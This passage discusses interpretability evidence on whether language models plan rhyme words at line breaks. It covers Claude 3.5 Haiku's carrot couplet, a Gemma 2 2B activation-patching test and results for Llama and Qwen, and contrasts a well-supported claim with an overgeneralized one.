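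Jacopin had chosen features by the words they promote, which may have favoured "say this next" features over planning features. So he also copied the entire activation at the newline, at every layer, from a poem that was identical except for its rhyme word. This moved the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. The result is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't keep a usable rhyme at the newline, but as Jacopin says, it has no bearing on Haiku.

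### Two versions of the claim

The evidence supports a claim along these lines:

In the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before it writes the second line. These representations influence the final word and some of the words before it. In a sample of 25 other poems, injecting a word's features usually made the line end with that word. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated.

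This version goes too far:

> Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry by choosing the final word at the line break and composing the rest of the line to reach it, as large language models generally do.

The second version generalizes a mechanism found in some poems to all the poems Haiku writes. It also describes a single chosen word, although Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. Its last clause conflicts with the results for Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, where changing the activation at the line break hardly changed the rhyme.
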